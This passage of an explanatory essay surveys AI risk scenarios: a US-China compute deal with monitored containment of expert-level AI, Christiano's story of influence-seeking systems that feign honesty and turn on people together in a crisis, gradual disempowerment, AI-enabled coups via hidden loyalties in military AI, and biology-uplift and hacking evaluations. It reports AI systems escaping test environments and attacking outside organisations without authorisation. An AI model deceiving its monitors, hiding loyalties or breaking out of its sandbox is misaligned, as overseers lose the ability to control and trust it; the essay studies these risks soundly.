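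Lifland estimates the risk of takeover at 72% under Plan D and 25% under Plan A, so moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total risk by about half a percentage point. He is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, and his co-authors disagree with him and with each other, mostly about the race. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D range from Kokotajlo's 10% to Ryan Greenblatt's 55%, while their estimates for Plan A all fall between 70% and 81%. Plan A therefore raises that chance by at least 60 points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. Their case for Plan A depends more on how dangerous they think a race would be than on how well they think the plan would work.

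Even the agreement about Plan A is fairly recent. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% for an earlier Plan A, which also gained ten years through international cooperation. None of the five now puts the risk under Plan A below 19%.

The table may also overstate the effect of the deal. A government that attempts Plan A probably takes misalignment seriously already, and might do better than average under any plan. Part of the gap between 72% and 25% would then come from the leaders rather than the deal, so persuading a reluctant government to sign would achieve less than the table suggests.

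### From the deal to the handover

In 2029 America proposes the deal and China accepts. Alexander says the team spent more time on this step than on almost any other, because China's behavior has to be believable. Chinese leaders worry about social disruption and loss of control, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. Since neither government trusts the other, the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

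The plan works by controlling chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so both are hard to hide. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100s' worth of chips declare them first, and within a year the two governments account for every company with more than about 2,800. Analysts compare the lists of purchases and sales and cannot trace about 1% of the computing power sold. Satellite images reveal half of that, and both governments offer money and amnesty to whoever has the rest. All new training stops during this process. Companies can keep running their existing models, while each country installs devices in the other's data centres to detect training.

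Research resumes in 2030 under rules that the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, but customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that this lets outsiders spot unsafe practices and see exactly what values a company is putting into its systems. Publishing also removes most of the reward for a secret discovery and lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up.

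The governments set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and America and China raise it together. By 2035 the best systems match top human experts in every field, and the ceiling stays there for about five years. The team thinks humans can still contain possibly misaligned AI systems at this level. The systems run in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Millions or billions of copies work on alignment inside the data centres. Alexander concedes that none of these precautions would contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling is set below that level.

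A long delay creates a new danger because chips accumulate. Kokotajlo explained that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and would go faster than the race the deal had prevented. The team's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, an adaptation of nuclear deterrence. Each country builds its new data centres within easy reach of the other's army, China in Canada and America in Mongolia. If the deal fails, America tries to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them first to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The governments also steer companies towards adding chips rather than finding better algorithms, because a leaked algorithm can't be taken back or destroyed the way a data centre can.

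Growth is still fast under Plan A. In the 2032 chapter the economy grows by about 50% in a year, and every American adult receives $45,000 from the sale of permits for chips and robots. Governments also limit the number of robots, partly because unequal growth could restart the rivalry between America and China. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic path leads to 50% growth in one year. Mowshowitz replies that slower growth would barely affect the recommendation, although it would shrink the payments that help keep voters in favor of the deal.

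By 2038 researchers have turned alignment into a science, and in 2040 regulators gradually loosen the ceiling. Humans hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut the AI systems down. Alexander describes the date as a storytelling choice. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them that long.

### What a secret project could achieve

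Plan A fails if somebody builds superintelligence in secret while everyone else waits, so the team modelled a covert project with about 500,000 H100s' worth of chips, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the modellers put the project's computing power at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. The project also could not easily use the legal expert-level systems for its research without being noticed, because monitors watch what people do with them. The modeller gave it about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040. In a similar calculation that Alexander reports, a project with a hidden 1.5% of the world's chips takes more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

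These estimates assume that computing power continues to limit progress. A commenter asked what would happen if the secret project found a design closer to the human brain that needed far fewer chips. The modeller replied that such jumps have been rare, and that people have been thinking about brain-like designs for a long time without success. This argument is reasonable, but its base rate comes from human researchers, and a secret project in 2036 might also have very capable AI systems.

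The modellers worry more about politics, and give about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much weaker by 2040. Over eleven years, that is a risk of about 6% a year, and at that rate a deal would have only a 21% chance of lasting 25 years. This risk is the main reason to prefer Plan A to a longer halt. As precedents from arms control, Alexander cites the START treaties between America and Russia, which lasted for decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. But the yearly risk might fall as monitoring improves, which would strengthen the case for Plan S.

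Mitchell Porter, another commenter, thinks the plan would fail long before 2040 even if nobody cheated. He argues that millions of AI systems as clever as the best human scientists would escape any political order, however strict its rules. The modeller had asked who would build the superintelligence, given that monitors can see all the legal research, and Porter's answer is that humans would no longer control events. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a billion fast, human-level AI researchers could plausibly solve alignment in a few years, provided they were honest. The two sides disagree about whether humans could get several years of honest work from systems they do not yet know how to align. There is some evidence for Porter's worry, since by the summer of 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations.

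### Asking "what happens next?"

The team writes its recommendations as stories because it thinks many proposals sound good only in the abstract. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how to test a proposal by trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which it makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could gain by acting differently, given what the others are doing. If an actor could gain, the writer has to add its move to the story or explain why the actor does not make it.

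The test led the team to change its plan. In an early version of the story, America and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. Each country would then have had a strong reason to keep training in secret, so each would have needed a way to check on the other, and much of the technology for that did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story and moved verification research up its list of immediate priorities. An abstract call for a "verified pause" could easily have hidden the problem, because people can call for one without specifying who installs what, and when.

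Other proposals do worse. The common demand that America beat China to AGI leaves open what America would do with a one-year lead, a question the writer Gwern raises. America could sabotage China's projects, bomb them, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the growth. Liability laws, which make companies pay for the harm they cause, would also do little in AI 2027, where the prospect of a lawsuit would barely affect the committee's vote on Agent-4. The team accepts that such laws could help in other futures, for example by discouraging careless products that criminals misuse.

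A proposal can pass and still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. The client can use the blueprint to reject an impossible building, but it doesn't settle who gets the contract. A detailed story can also make its writer overconfident, because people tend to judge events they can easily imagine as more likely.

The writers can also miss things, even after years of work on scenarios. In Plan A, Congress passes only minor laws before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he now regrets this order, because domestic rules would probably be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. American rules would also slow China, whose companies train on the outputs of American models and benefit when algorithms leak. That month the team proposed several domestic measures, including one that would let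 companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old.

### Letting other people play the actors

A tabletop exercise tests a plan by having different people play the actors in it. A writer who wants a treaty to hold may not look very hard for ways to break it, but a player whose job is to make China win will look hard for them. The AI Futures Project says this is why its own exercises produce stories that are roughly in equilibrium.

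The largest published body of experience with such games about AI comes from Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies. Teams choose their research and policies, and facilitators work out the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between the teams destabilised the simulated world, and cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. International agreements and challenges to them recurred across the games. Cybersecurity played a critical role, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game dramatically.

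These findings fit Plan A quite well. Players who start as rivals can see why a deal would help them, and the deal then comes under strain, much as one would expect from the modellers' 50%. But the evidence consists of facilitators' observations, with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a particular rule made the agreements last longer. The share of games that end in a treaty also cannot serve as the probability of a real treaty, because the players know they are in a game about AI risk and face no voters, generals or shareholders, and the designers decide how quickly AI improves and how hard alignment is. A game can show that an actor has a tempting move that the planners overlooked, but it cannot show whether guards could contain an expert-level AI for five years.

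### Better algorithms

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post raises a more basic objection. They argue that limits on giant data centres cannot prevent extinction if researchers remain free to share ideas, because someone may publish an algorithm that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, as America has done with knowledge of nuclear weapons. Plan A does nearly the opposite by requiring companies to publish their research.

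Another participant pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress through regulation. One Plan A author added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a system is safe, but was open to stricter rules if governments became willing to impose them. Another reply was that if only the US and Chinese governments knew a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and inspecting data centres would no longer reassure anyone.

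It is less clear whether regulators could slow algorithmic progress enough. According to a podcast host in the same discussion, Romeo Dean, one of the six authors, conceded that transparency alone would not do so and that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. Another commenter imagines an Indian company finding a technique that makes its models subtly smarter and publishing only a vague description of it. In this scenario, academics complain to an American agency whose 200 staff are also handling complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency has spoken to its Indian counterpart, several other companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

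That would be a serious problem for Plan A, because the low estimate for covert projects assumes that few new algorithms reach them. The commenter would rather dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One author called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried mainly that a small secret project would gain a larger advantage in a world that had given up its other chips.

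### Leaders who ignore their incentives

A reader of the essay on scenario scrutiny objected that governments do not behave like rational players. If Xi Jinping went on television and insulted Donald Trump's record on AI, America's interests would stay the same, but its policy might change completely. The AI Futures Project allows for actors who misjudge their own interests, as long as the writer states the reason. This rule is sensible for a story but does not help much with forecasting, because actors can go against their interests in countless ways and a scenario can follow only one.

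*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's online forum, finds the same weakness in the team's own list of ways the plan could fail. In those scenarios the monitoring usually works, but regulators defer to companies, officials approve safety cases because they want to succeed, or a leader dares the world to stop him. The threat to destroy data centres gives governments a reason to stay in the deal, but it does not make officials read safety cases more sceptically. The weakness matters most around 2040, when regulators decide that the AI systems are trustworthy and a mistake can no longer be reversed.

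Even rational leaders might refuse to sign. One critic cited by Mowshowitz expects China to accept equality with America but not permanent inferiority, but the deal in the story gives America 35% of the world's chips and robots and China only 20%. Mowshowitz agrees that there may be no terms both sides would accept. He adds that peace treaties often look impossible until shortly before the parties sign them, and that few people in January 2020 expected governments to order lockdowns and hand out trillions in cash. The pandemic shows that governments can change course abruptly, but it gives no reason to expect them to choose this plan over another.

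### Taking over the companies

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asks why the American government does not nationalise the AI companies. The government could use the Defense Production Act, has nationalised companies before, and once banned alcohol. The reader argues that the candidate with the simplest and most drastic idea would win an election about AI, and that a government that believed in superintelligence would be very unlikely to leave it in private hands.

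Plan B already contains something close to this, since the president there controls a single merged project. Kokotajlo opposes it because he thinks any monopoly on advanced AI is dangerous, whether a chief executive or a president controls it. A president with the only army of superhuman AI systems could use it against domestic opponents, which is hard to do with nuclear weapons. He wants many companies in many countries to have similar systems, so that no one can dominate the rest.

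This explains why a government should not take over the companies, but not why it would refrain. That question remains open after 2029, when the story becomes a prediction. By then, inspectors have listed every large data centre and companies have published their methods, so a takeover would be easier than before. It would also damage the deal, because the American officials who approve safety cases would be judging their own government's systems.

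## Gradual loss of control: varying how fast society comes to rely on AI

*AI 2027* and Plan A both depend on decisions that a few powerful people could have made differently, such as a committee's vote on Agent-4 and a deal between two governments. In scenarios of gradual loss of control, nobody makes a decision of that size. Companies, governments and households hand one task after another to AI systems, usually for sensible reasons, until people can no longer change where their society is heading. The key variable is the speed of deployment, meaning how fast people put AI systems to work and come to depend on them. Deployment can be fast even if the systems improve without a sudden jump.

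### Getting what you can measure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote an influential early version, *What failure looks like*, in March 2019. It offers a two-part story as an alternative to the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise. Christiano thought that picture was probably wrong.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob judge whether Alice would build the society he wants is much harder to learn by trial and error, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was good. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects AI to become good at persuading Bob well before it becomes good at advising him.

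Institutions already pursue measurable targets, and AI would make them much better at it. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. At first, people notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the tricks become more complicated, people need AI systems to find them, and those systems are also trained on goals that are easy to measure. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their profits to improve the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

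There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Educated people can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

### Systems that seek influence

The second part of Christiano's story involves more serious misalignment. Developers train AI by searching through many possible systems and keeping those that perform well. A system that sought influence for itself would also perform well, because good performance earns it more work and more trust.

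Christiano did not know how often developers would end up with a system that seeks influence. One reason to expect this often is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a single narrow target. But developers improve their systems gradually, so they might get one that does roughly the right thing before any system is clever enough to gain by pretending. He considered it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

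AI systems that seek influence are hard to remove once they exist. If a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. A monitor has to outthink the systems it watches, and if the monitor is itself an AI, it too is selected for seeming honest.

For years the influence-seekers behave well, because being useful benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack disrupts some automated systems. Their failures create unfamiliar conditions for other systems, which fail in turn. If society can no longer recover from such a breakdown, influence-seekers gain more by grabbing control of whatever comes next than by continuing to serve people. Their incentives all change at once, so they can turn on people together without agreeing on a plan. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders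 give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Any attempt to respond may run into the same problem.

Smaller failures would probably come first. An automated company might steal its customers' money, for example. But a society that deals well with small failures may never experience a medium-sized one, and so may never see a reason to pay to reduce its dependence on AI.

Christiano thought that a fast takeoff would leave less time for AI to spread through society, and that the same problems would then occur inside an AI company. *AI 2027* follows this pattern quite closely, since Agent-3 learns to impress its graders and Agent-4 seeks influence. Largely the same things go wrong in both scenarios, but in Christiano's version millions of people work alongside the systems and have a chance to notice.

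### Losing influence to AI that obeys

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, describes a loss of control that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers and customers. This gives people power over both, because they can refuse to work, fight or buy. According to the paper, AI that does these jobs more cheaply takes that power away, even if nobody intends it to.

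The table sets out the steps of this argument, followed by Christiano's two additions, with an invented example of each.

| Step | Example | Does it require misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human labour | A bank replaces its loan officers because AI is cheaper | No |
| Firms and states depend less on people | A government collects most of its taxes from highly automated companies | No |
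| The pressure that kept them responsive weakens | A general strike barely affects production | No |
| Economy, culture and state reinforce one another's drift | Automated companies pay for media that favour automation, and voters accept laws that speed it up | No |
| Institutions pursue measures that no longer match what people want | A police force suppresses complaints | Yes, in a mild form |
| Influence-seeking systems fail together | Automated forces ignore their commanders during a war | Yes, in a severe form |

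In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises this scenario and summarises how it would unfold. In the economy, people lose their part in decisions as well as their jobs. In culture, a flood of AI-generated material changes which ideas spread, and some of it exploits human weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy works efficiently but leaves citizens no way to take part. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the most extreme version to cattle on an industrial farm.

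*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces a similar story to a flowchart in which AI becomes capable and spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford to survive. The flowchart makes the problem look like poverty, but for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the loss of bargaining power matters more than the loss of income. A rich government could replace the income with payments like those in Plan A, but people living on them would have no labour to withhold if the government cut the payments.

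*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* treats this path as the baseline even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power. Competition would encourage this, since a manager who insists on checking every decision will lose business to one who lets a faster AI decide.

A serious objection is that obedient AI could also help people resist, since no previous group that lost bargaining power had such capable advisers. Voters could ask their AI systems which laws were weakening them, and use the systems to organise. The strength of this objection depends on who can afford the best systems, because a lobbying firm's obedient AI would work for the firm. The scenario is therefore much more convincing if AI systems are aligned only to their individual owners than if they are also aligned to the interests of people in general.

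### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to take far longer to come to rely on AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to do so. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods does not suddenly change society. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same title use programming as an example. The method is the large language model, the product is an AI code editor, the first users build simple apps with it, and eventually software becomes extremely personalised.

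They have several kinds of evidence:

- They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical techniques that were decades old.
- The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, which did well in the company's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.
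- In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption has risen since.
- Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to change their layouts, their hiring and the way they organised work.

Electricity is the most relevant case for loss of control, because it shows that buying a technology is much quicker than reorganising around it. Unlike an electric motor, however, a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own adoption, for example by learning a company's procedures and training its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this argument and respond that much of the knowledge an organisation relies on exists only in its employees' heads, and that experimenting on real people and companies is slow and costly. These limits probably rule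 out overnight change in hospitals and courts, but they are less reassuring for office work in which mistakes do little harm.

They also expect people to stay in control once AI is widespread. People can keep control without approving every action, for example through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns. As AI takes over other tasks, they expect more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it. Companies would have a financial reason to keep these jobs, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had a careful safety culture and became the leader, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. This example is encouraging, but it covers only a handful of companies, and car crashes are much easier to see than the manipulation of a customer.

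In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they have not written a rival to *AI 2027*. They think that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence soon, and that human decisions could lead to radically different futures. They also treat slow adoption and easy control as separate claims, so a reader can accept the first without the second. Gradual loss of control could still happen if adoption is slow and control is hard, because it requires AI to spread widely but not quickly.

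### One benefits office at two speeds

Suppose a national benefits agency buys an AI system to decide claims. The agency wants quick decisions and few complaints. The system learns that people complain less when its refusals make an appeal sound hopeless.

If deployment is slow, the agency tries the system in one region for two years. Caseworkers elsewhere still decide claims by hand, so auditors can compare the regions. The auditors find that people in the trial region rarely appeal, even when their claims were wrongly refused. The agency brings in caseworkers from other regions while engineers retrain the system, and it adds the share of wrong refusals to its targets.

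If deployment is fast, the finance minister sees how much other ministries have saved and orders the system into every region within six months. The caseworkers find other jobs. The auditors now use AI too, and their AI earns good ratings for finishing audits without disputes. Complaints fall, and the minister calls the programme a success. Three years later a journalist discovers the trick. By then nobody at the agency can decide a claim by hand, and millions of people need their money on Friday, so the system keeps running while the agency looks for a solution.

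The AI is equally capable in both versions and has the same fault. The versions diverge when the agency can no longer work without the system. People find the fault before that point in the slow version and after it in the fast one. Nobody in the fast version would have recognized the branch point at the time, because all that happened was that the last caseworkers resigned.

The same comparison applies to the whole economy. Suppose AI can do 40% of all paid work, and people find new work equal to 1% of the original total each year. If firms take 40 years to automate that 40%, people lose 1% and gain 1% each year, so there is no net loss. If firms take four years, about one parliamentary term, people lose 10% and gain 1% each year, and end up with 36% less work than they started with.

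The calculation assumes that AI cannot also do the new work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving to tasks that nobody has automated yet. But if AI eventually does those tasks better too, the slow path leads to the same outcome several decades later, unless people have used the time to change who owns the systems or what the law requires of them.

Slow adoption may also lead to heavy reliance. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. He and Kapoor argue that bad control is bad for business, but this argument does not cover decisions that help the company by misleading customers or regulators, which are the ones Christiano worries about. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation to prevent those. Regulation ended similar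 races to the bottom in meatpacking and aviation, but those regulators answered to governments that still depended on their citizens' work.

### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 Jedlička criticized the gradual scenarios on different grounds, saying that they treat people as onlookers. He was responding to Kulveit and colleagues and to a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, lost jobs and weakened institutions lead to further losses, but never to a movement strong enough to change course.

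Jedlička draws on history and sociology to suggest what is missing. People act on their interpretation of events, as when customers who believe a healthy bank will fail withdraw their money and ruin it. If the public blames AI for layoffs, it may demand restrictions even if bad management was the cause. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects workers who lose out to AI to organise more effectively than earlier groups because many are skilled professionals. Others would defend the technology because their jobs depend on it or because they have grown attached to AI companions. He imagines the two groups becoming hostile political blocs.

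He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than America does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly, so they would adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of superintelligence before any superintelligence exists. People's reactions to a sufficiently alarming prediction could even prevent it from coming true. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make the related complaint that more hopeful writers expect AI simply to remove the faults of human institutions.

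The criticism is right that a smooth global decline requires hundreds of governments and billions of people to react in much the same way, which they have never done before. It is weaker as an argument that people would keep control. Christiano's 2019 scenario already included popular movements for reform, which he expected to be badly directed. He also expected some countries to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička himself notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolution but assume that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would work.

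Jedlička's historical examples do not settle this. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts written by people, and in the gradual scenarios people lose that kind of leverage. A strike that could win lasting rules in the first years of automation might not even delay production twenty years later.

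Slow deployment of AI leaves people with leverage for longer, but it may never make them angry enough to use it. If 1% of jobs disappear each year, most people will hardly notice, whereas a loss of 10% in a single year would dominate the next election. The most dangerous speed may therefore be somewhere in between, slow enough to avoid a revolt but too fast for institutions to adapt. Neither Jedlička nor the writers he criticises say where that range lies.

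Countries that adopt AI slowly would improve the odds of humans keeping control, if those countries survived as independent powers. They would still have people who could run a benefits office or a power grid without AI, and faster adopters could look at them and see what they themselves had given up. Their survival would depend largely on military competition, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out of their analysis. A country might safely keep human caseworkers for decades, but keeping human pilots would be much harder if its neighbour's automated aircraft won every exercise.

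Conflict could also make the outcome worse. Christiano expected an unrecoverable failure of automated systems to begin during a crisis, and a struggle between Jedlička's two blocs would be such a crisis. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He offers no probabilities and says he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. His paper gives good reasons to add branches to *Gradual Disempowerment*, but several of those branches still end with people losing control. In one, a government automates its police and army to contain the unrest, so whoever commands those forces no longer needs soldiers willing to obey.

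## Misuse: varying who controls the strongest systems

In misuse scenarios, the AI follows instructions and the danger comes from the people giving them. A government that automates its police and army, for example, could turn them on its own citizens even if every machine worked as its makers intended. The key variable is how many people can use the strongest systems, and under what restrictions. A few people with sole access might seize power, while access for everyone might let a small group kill a great many people.

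### Seizing power without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 for the research group Forethought, starts from a weakness of ordinary coups, which is that nobody can carry one out alone. A general needs soldiers who will surround the parliament, and a president who cancels an election needs officials who will stop the count. Any of them can refuse, and the coup fails if enough of them do. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check:

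- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- The people who run an AI company could secretly build in a loyalty to themselves. For example, military robots could pass every security test and then join a coup after the army deploys them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

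A head of state might openly order loyal robots because he already commands the army. The head of a company lacks that authority and would need a hidden loyalty or a long period of exclusive access. The table shows one such sequence for an invented company head. The safeguards are versions of those that Davidson and his co-authors recommend.

| What happens | What would break the sequence |
|---|---|
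| The chief and two deputies use the company's best model without restrictions or records | Rules against misuse that also bind senior staff, with logs that outsiders can inspect |
| The model gives them better political and military advice than anyone else can get | The company shares its strongest systems with several other bodies, including the legislature |
| They have the model build a version for the army that will side with them | Independent auditors search the system for hidden loyalties |
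| The army uses it in nearly all its drones because no other system is as good | The army buys from several independent suppliers |
| Human crews leave, so nobody remains who could refuse an order | The government accepts only systems that refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them |
| The drones surround the parliament | Hardly anything |

The audit is probably the least reliable of these safeguards. Auditors would have to find a goal that a system hides, which OpenBrain's safety team struggles to do in *AI 2027*. Somebody would have put this loyalty there on purpose, though, so a training record or a worried employee might reveal it. But if AI systems did most of the research, as they do at OpenBrain by June 2027, three people might be enough to keep the secret.

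If the plotter is the president, several safeguards fail together, because he influences what the army buys and which rules it follows. Courts, legislators and companies would have to stop him, and they would need AI that can keep up with his. In the Slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of ten to twenty people controls the strongest systems, so nobody would be able to stop such a president.

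The argument is largely theoretical, since nobody has attempted a coup of this kind. A plotter also could not ask many people to check the AI's work without revealing the plot, so he would have to trust the AI more than an honest leader would. AI agents have already attacked outside organisations without authorisation, and a misaligned system could carry out the coup and keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could cause an AI takeover while trying to seize power.

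### What novices can do with AI

If anyone can use the strongest systems, the usual worry is about a person who wants to cause mass death but lacks the skill. Researchers call the help AI gives such a person "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the ordinary internet. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know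 which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at this, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

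The trial was too small to show that AI does not help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but hardly anyone in either group finished, so they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. However, the models tested are now more than a year old, and better ones might help more.

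On computer-based tasks, AI of the same generation made a much larger difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, the study had only 57 participants, none of whom did any laboratory work.

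The two results are compatible if AI passes on knowledge much more easily than manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The most worrying user may therefore be a trained scientist who lacks one speciality, and neither experiment recruited such people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). This is some evidence that trained people seek such help, but it does not show that they wanted a weapon or could have made one.

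### What the developers concluded in 2026

Developers also test their own models before release. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2, its threshold for models that could help people develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the evidence from the company's report. Teams that included experts used the model to work on scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But they gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

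The model therefore saved people a lot of time on plans that would probably not have worked. The exercise shows little about what would happen in a laboratory or how much a novice would gain. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also updated the threshold by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so a verdict from early in the year may not mean the same as one from November.

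Developers have stronger evidence that their models can hack. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers this skill dangerous enough to offer the model in two versions. The widely available one, Fable 5.2, blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, while organisations can apply for access to the less restricted Mythos. The test does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and a defender who finds it first can repair it, as Firefox's makers have been doing with Anthropic's models.

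### How long a restriction lasts

Anthropic's models run on computers that it controls, so it can restrict them and watch for misuse. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) lists cyberattacks and surveillance among the activities the company has stopped. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot take it back or see what people do with it.

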